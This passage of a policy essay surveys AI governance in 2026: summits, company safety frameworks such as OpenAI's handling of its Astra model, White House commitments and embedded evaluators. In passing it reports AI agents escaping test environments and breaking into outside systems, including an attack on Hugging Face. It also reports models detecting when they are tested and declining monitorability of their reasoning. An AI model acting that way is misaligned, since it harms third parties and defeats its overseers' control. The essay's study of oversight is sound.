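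The Bridgetown meeting shows that one summit can address both development and severe risk. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The summit's Call to Action, however, urges governments and companies to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, which is much easier to agree on than oversight.

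A year is very short for a negotiation among nearly 200 countries, and Guterres will not be there to lead it. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Dialogue's session in May is an obvious place to start the negotiation, but someone will have to persuade governments to use it that way.

Another route is the G20, a group of major economies that the UK will chair in 2027. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, as EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs American and Chinese support. Both countries already belong to the G20, whereas neither the Paris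 Call nor a new coalition can guarantee that both would be members.

### What the summits have achieved

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Oxford Martin School, credits the series with growing participation but argues that its organisation limits its lasting effect on policy. Each host sets its own agenda, and the secretariat is improvised. The review recommends a permanent secretariat, coordinated agendas, technical meetings between summits and two tracks of participation, presumably one for broad public engagement and one for sustained work on frontier AI. Bengio, who chairs the scientific report that the series created, is one of the fourteen co-authors, so the recommendations partly reflect the view of a participant in the series.

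The history of the series supports the diagnosis. The subject changed with the host, from severe risks in Britain to investment in France and development in India. The institutions doing technical work today, such as the British institute and the network of its counterparts, date from the first two summits, which had narrower agendas. This does not prove that narrow agendas work better, because institutions founded in 2023 and 2024 have also had longer to establish themselves. A second track would protect the technical work from the next host's preferences. It could also recreate the problem at Bletchley if poorer countries took part only in the public event while a few rich ones made the decisions elsewhere.

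Better organisation would do little about the rivalry between the two leading AI powers, which Tanner and colleagues consider a serious constraint. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI that favours growth. In July, 29 countries agreed in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative with no Western members and few African ones. Participants in the Brookings forum doubted that the UN would produce anything substantial unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. Such cooperation seems a more promising start than another general declaration, because each government could see what it was gaining and check whether the other had kept its word.

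### Diplomats as hosts, researchers as guests

Scientists organised the 1975 meeting themselves, whereas at the AI summits governments choose the subject, the wording and the guests, including the researchers. Bengio's organisation could endorse the Paris Call, but it is not one of the governments or developers that would have to carry out the call. The UN panel's scientists came to Geneva only to present evidence, and its co-chairs argued that making recommendations would politicise the panel.

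Governments have advantages as conveners. They can pass laws, many answer to voters, and they can take up subjects that researchers would rather avoid, as the biologists at Asilomar in 1975 avoided the subject of weapons. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and asked for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

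A government that dislikes a summit's outcome can decline to sign, whereas a biologist who had opposed the Asilomar declaration still had to follow the 1976 rules to keep a grant from the National Institutes of Health. No funder or regulator has similar power over the United States or China.

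## Safety frameworks written by AI companies

Governments have not agreed on what would make an AI model too dangerous to build or release, so several frontier AI companies have set their own limits. They publish these limits in policies called safety frameworks, which cover the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has any of them.

A company that fears its models could help people make biological weapons, for example, first describes how much help would be dangerous, which is called a capability threshold. The company then tests each new model, often with outside experts. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company adds safeguards before releasing the model and sometimes before training it further. Some safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that scan conversations and block certain answers), keep users from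 getting dangerous help. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers.

This arrangement lets a company promise expensive safeguards years ahead and pay for them only when a model needs them. It works only if the tests are good, but the International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

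### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that followed Asilomar. A chess program was at level 1 and the chatbots of the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

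The biologists of 1975 could assign a containment level before an experiment began, because the estimated risk depended on ingredients they knew. But nobody can reliably predict an AI model's capabilities from the data and computing power that go into it, so a company learns which safeguards the model needs only after at least partly building it.

Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not shown that the model could do so. The safeguards include classifiers, checks on trusted users who need exemptions, rewards for people who find ways past the classifiers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

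The levels have mattered less since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the levels describe only the safeguards the company already has. For more capable models, Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and now wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. That is understandable when nobody knows which controls will work on models that don't exist yet, but it is harder to check. An inspector in 1976 could see whether a laboratory had an air lock, whereas two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is strong, as Anthropic acknowledges.

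### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds for each. Models that reach the High threshold need safeguards before release, and models that reach the Critical threshold also need them during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

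In early August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra, a model still in development, and concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

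OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further tests settled the question. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models write attacks on known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI's researchers built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While attacking these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

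On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first Critical model, and that its safeguards were nevertheless good enough for release. In tests with jailbreaks (tricks for getting prohibited help), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past the model, OpenAI added classifiers, along with monitors that can stop a task. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI launched the model that month as GPT-6 Astra.

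OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

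The framework deserves only part of the credit, since the two-week pause was a response to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. That attack, the worst known incident of the summer, also exposed a gap in the framework. The agents were running on a model other than Astra, one that OpenAI had not rated Critical, the top threshold. They attacked during a cybersecurity test, which is supposed to reveal danger. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that goes beyond its current framework.

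One of Astra's safeguards is a set of monitors that check both its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor that reasoning. One of the monitors' two sources of evidence had therefore become less reliable in the model that most needed monitoring.

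### The promises made in Seoul

Safety frameworks spread beyond a few companies largely because of the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

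METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found published safety policies from twelve companies and compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Only eight had set conditions for halting development, the most demanding of the promises made in Seoul. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had not.

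Two of the Seoul signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had not yet published a full framework as of July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Zhipu's chief executive had also signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing two months before the Seoul summit.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helps the companies write their frameworks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical reports on how to assess and manage severe risks, and its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to the Forum's reports and to the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies learn from one another. But the Forum cannot inspect its members or make them adopt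 a threshold.

### What three companies promise in late 2026

The frameworks of the three highest-rated companies share a basic design but differ in what they cover and how much they depend on what competitors do.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, misalignment and automated AI research |
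| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | An internal governance body |
| How rivals' conduct matters | Firm promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Some security measures fully pay off only if the whole industry adopts them |

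Anthropic has changed its promises the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic describes the industry-wide measures as necessary to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, but does not promise to take them alone.

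Anthropic promises to delay in two cases if it builds a model that can do the work of its research staff but Anthropic cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and the delay then lasts until Anthropic matches their safeguards. Neither promise applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, or if Anthropic can't tell, though Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even then.

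Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards and the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened when it wrote the policy. The argument has some force, but every company can use it, and if they all do, nobody stops. An unconditional promise would also matter most in a race with one careless rival. The biologists who deferred experiments in 1974 asked everyone else to join them but did not make their own restraint depend on whether others agreed.

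OpenAI had moved in this direction earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that the company used to rule out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under its April 2025 framework, it may release a model rated High with adequate safeguards, and would consider releasing one rated Critical if a rival had already released something similar. To use this exception, OpenAI would have to announce that it was doing so, judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. It did not use the exception for Astra, arguing instead that the safeguards were sufficient.

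In the same revision, OpenAI removed political persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks and left it to its terms of service. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, calls OpenAI's new text clearly better than the old one but not "much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

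Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. In April the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains and a stricter security standard. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes both changes but finds the new section on governance thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgment. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' policies, an internal body must approve a safety case before any broad release. The scientists in Venice had suggested that independent experts do this.

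Not every change has weakened these frameworks. Anthropic (2026) presented its rewrite partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. One goal was to find weaknesses in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, though Anthropic made that assessment itself.

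### The threshold Anthropic has met

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. Under its policy, the threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

"Double" here means two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and find methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years make a gain of 9 × 9, or 81, so progress would have doubled if developers achieved roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year. Making each researcher twice as productive would not be enough by itself, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

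The disclosure appeared in a filing for Anthropic's sale of shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as explaining that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, tentatively concluding that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

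Once this threshold is crossed, Anthropic's policy commits it to log and search all critical work on AI development, run ambitious security projects, and publish the results subject to outside review. The policy requires a halt only in the two competitive situations described above. Dario Amodei may have gone further than the policy required when he postponed the company's next pre-training run on 30 November. Outsiders can't be sure, because the requirement depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals.

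### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known independent scores. For its Summer 2026 edition, seven academics and advocates graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of them safety frameworks. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, with evidence up to 3 June. Each reviewer gave letter grades and written reasons, and the institute averaged the grades. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary gives these results:

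| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

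These grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of the reviewers, Stuart Russell, has signed its calls for restraint. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. The lower grades are also hard to interpret. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no frameworks but still got a D-, partly because the reviewers took Chinese regulation into account. xAI had published one but did only slightly better, because the reviewers found nothing in it that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

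The written criticisms are more useful than the letters because anyone can check them against the frameworks. The reviewers wanted measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who can stop a release. They advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety group, and found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives.

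Russell accused companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates at least Anthropic's written position, since the company still promises to delay in some circumstances. But he is right that its policy no longer rules out such a release.

### Authors and judges of their own rules

The main objection to safety frameworks is that each company writes its own rules, decides whether it has broken them and can change them. For example, on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people tricking the model into helping them, which a few dishonest employees would barely affect. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard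 shortly before it had to meet it, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research in July 2026 and declared four months later that it had met the narrower threshold. This suggests that a company that amends its rules is not always trying to escape them.

The companies' role in judging risk is as much of a problem as their role in writing the frameworks. Anthropic's own experts draft its Risk Reports, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must also approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on what rivals are doing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on a review of the risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model. Outside review is compulsory only if a report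 covers models past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for it. OpenAI has since let four organisations examine its safety work from inside the company, but none of them can veto a release.

Biologists in 1976 also judged their own experiments first, but the National Institutes of Health then checked their estimates against a single set of containment levels that applied to every laboratory it funded. AI companies do not even use the same list of dangers. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the abilities that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical would not by themselves trigger any requirement under it. Anthropic still restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic deserves credit for this caution, but no rule required the restriction, and the company could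 just as easily have decided otherwise.

Defenders of the frameworks can point to what companies have sacrificed to follow them. OpenAI delayed work on its best model and gave a large share of its computing power to monitoring, and Anthropic built classifiers that sometimes inconvenience paying customers. A company that wanted only good publicity could have written a less demanding framework. These sacrifices don't prove that the safeguards are sufficient, but they make it hard to dismiss the frameworks as publicity.

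Defenders of the frameworks also argue that voluntary rules can become law, as the biologists' rules became conditions of funding. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the European Union's AI Act. Under the California law, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. This makes the law enforceable, unlike the Seoul commitments, although $1 million is a small sum for companies of this size.

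The law does not tell a developer where to set its thresholds. Companies have begun to separate their legal duties from their voluntary promises. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It kept its Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond those rules. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for requirements that differ from its policy. A company in California can weaken the framework it files under the law without the state's approval, but it must publish the change and give its reasons.

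## Voluntary commitments by AI companies to the US government

Besides writing their own safety frameworks, AI companies have twice made joint promises to the White House, to President Biden starting in July 2023 and to President Trump in September 2026. A company that breaks either set faces no penalty. Between the two sets, Trump created a voluntary process for developers to let the government test their most powerful models before release.

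### The promises of 2023 and how well companies kept them

Seven companies signed the first commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, and Apple joined in July 2024. In outline, they promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders search their models for dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming;
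2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
5. develop ways to mark audio and images made by AI;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, with the results of safety tests;
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. support AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

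*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) explains that the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July text covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so it did not apply to a company's next model if that model only equalled GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

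The researchers then graded all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, counting only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst, with four.

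The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none met all three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because the average would have been below 21% even if the other five companies had each met two indicators.

A company can score low without having broken a commitment, because only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has some reason not to describe it. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and had little or nothing to mark. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse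 there.

The study also can't show that the promises changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest, and the early signatories did better than the later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business better. They attribute the overall result partly to the design of the commitments, since nobody had set up a way to monitor them. They recommend that future promises specify what counts as evidence and require companies to report on their progress, for example after six months.

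### Testing before release under the order of June 2026

Trump repealed many of Biden's AI policies on returning to office, but the 2023 commitments remained. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, its most advanced model at the time. The model's apparent ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed officials, and plans for a new order followed. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared the text would make the United States lose its lead over China. He signed an order without a ceremony on 2 June.

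The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

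Suppose a company has nearly finished a model that is very good at breaking into computers. If the NSA finds that the model qualifies, the company might give officials access on 1 March and selected banks and power companies access from 31 March, so that they can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. The order would not stop the company from releasing the model to everyone on 1 March instead, because it expressly creates no power to require a licence or approval. The order also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at cyberattacks but could help someone make a biological weapon.

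Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need for something it had dismantled in its first year.

Secrecy about the threshold is harder to defend than secrecy about the tests. Publishing the test questions could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But outsiders who don't know the threshold can't judge whether it is sensible or whether the government applies it equally. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it dislikes, such as Anthropic. On 9 September the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the framework that officials had drawn up under the order.

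A voluntary review can still affect how companies behave. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. The firm also thinks the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

### The incidents behind the accord, and who signed it

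The June order dealt with people who might use AI to attack computers. Over the summer it became clear that AI models were also attacking computers without being asked to. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

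On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. The same day, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

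The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company is given as xAI in some reports and SpaceX in others. All of their companies except Musk's had made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had also made those commitments but did not sign this time.

### Four layers of control

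The text fills a single page, apart from the signatures. Companies that train and release frontier models should have:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
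3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

If an agent gets out of a company's test environment and breaks into a hospital's server, the company's monitors should detect and stop it. If the monitors fail, the internal team should find out why and make sure engineers repair them, and the external auditor should check the repair. The board committee should hear about all of it, because directors at some companies might otherwise learn of the failure from the press.

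Listed companies already check their accounts in layers like these. But accounting standards come from outside the company, whereas the accord's only standard for AI controls is that they work as intended, and the company decides what it intends. A developer whose monitors flagged only the most blatant attacks could pass its audit. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which would help if the standards are demanding.

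TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that the accord mentions no consequences for companies that break it. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and committed to the measures either way. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

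### The deadlines announced in December

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, after its AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to check that its models are safe |
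| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check that the company is complying |

These dates improve on the 2023 commitments because anyone will be able to ask in January whether Meta has an auditor. They are less useful for judging the quality of the audits. The companies must hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to apply, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal, so they could differ across the six companies.

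The deadline for auditors should be easy for Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had brought in evaluators before December.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Safety also depends heavily on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model is running, which no test of the model alone can reveal. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the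 Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic announced the first of the new arrangements on 15 October, a month after Amodei promised it in his essay on pacing AI. Six employees of METR, the non-profit evaluator, now have company computers and office space. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

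Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Independent evaluators can see the evidence and tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be expert in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

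METR soon had to use the arrangement on a sensitive subject, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, five days before Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

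That is a reasonable justification, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could undermine safety. But a company protecting its commercial lead would say the same thing, and readers cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This makes the report more trustworthy, but readers still have to trust METR's account of the missing evidence, much of which METR itself found open to more than one interpretation.

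OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving four organisations, each working within an agreed scope: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert their own safety controls or those of their successors. The team will look for such attempts in training, tests and the company's everyday use of the models, and will examine whether the models' reasoning would reveal them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

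The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls an essential part of the agreement.

These projects are narrower than the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and is glad the pilot exists at all, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He observes that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a claim he finds plausible.

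Evaluators need more than access. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed their expertise and the need for tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Finding enough experts is a practical problem, as METR already works inside two of the six companies and the other four are supposed to hire auditors by the end of the month. An evaluator that needs a company's invitation may also hesitate to embarrass that company, although METR was willing to publicise the redactions.

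### A step towards law, or a substitute for it

The best argument for the accord is that it gives companies and auditors practice before anyone writes a law. Legislators who wanted to require AI audits today would have to guess what auditors need to see, how long an audit takes and which secrets deserve protection. By the end of 2027 they could have evidence from several companies. METR's report already suggests that a law should let a public body read the unredacted version. Voluntary schemes also let companies try different methods, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, whereas an early law might entrench a poor one.

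Critics can reply that the White House also presented the 2023 commitments as a temporary measure until regulation arrived. Three years later, after AI models had broken into other organisations' computers, the federal government responded with another voluntary accord. Basu says the accord formalises self-regulation as Washington's response to the failures. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Wang and colleagues warned that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

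OpenAI's pilot shows how a weak common standard can make it easier for a company to abandon a stronger promise of its own. Altman's pledge was stronger than the accord, but once the accord existed, OpenAI could point to it and claim to have kept its word.

For now the critics seem closer to the truth, because the president, who would have to sign any new federal law, says companies should police themselves. But the practice argument doesn't depend on his agreement, because trained auditors and tested procedures would be just as useful to a later government if companies let the auditors publish enough for others to learn from.

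### The government's part in 1976 and in 2026

The National Institutes of Health announced its guidelines sixteen months after the Asilomar meeting, and biologists who ignored them could then lose their grants. More than three years after AI companies made their first commitments to the White House, no federal agency has made funding or permission depend on compliance with them.

One reason is that the NIH paid for most of the research it wanted to control, while AI companies raise their money from investors and customers. The government still has some power over them, partly because it is a customer itself. It was in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract when the company announced Claude Mythos. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. If the government is prepared to do that, it could presumably make the four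 layers a condition of federal contracts. This would not affect a developer that sold nothing to the government, but it would give the accord a penalty without waiting for Congress.

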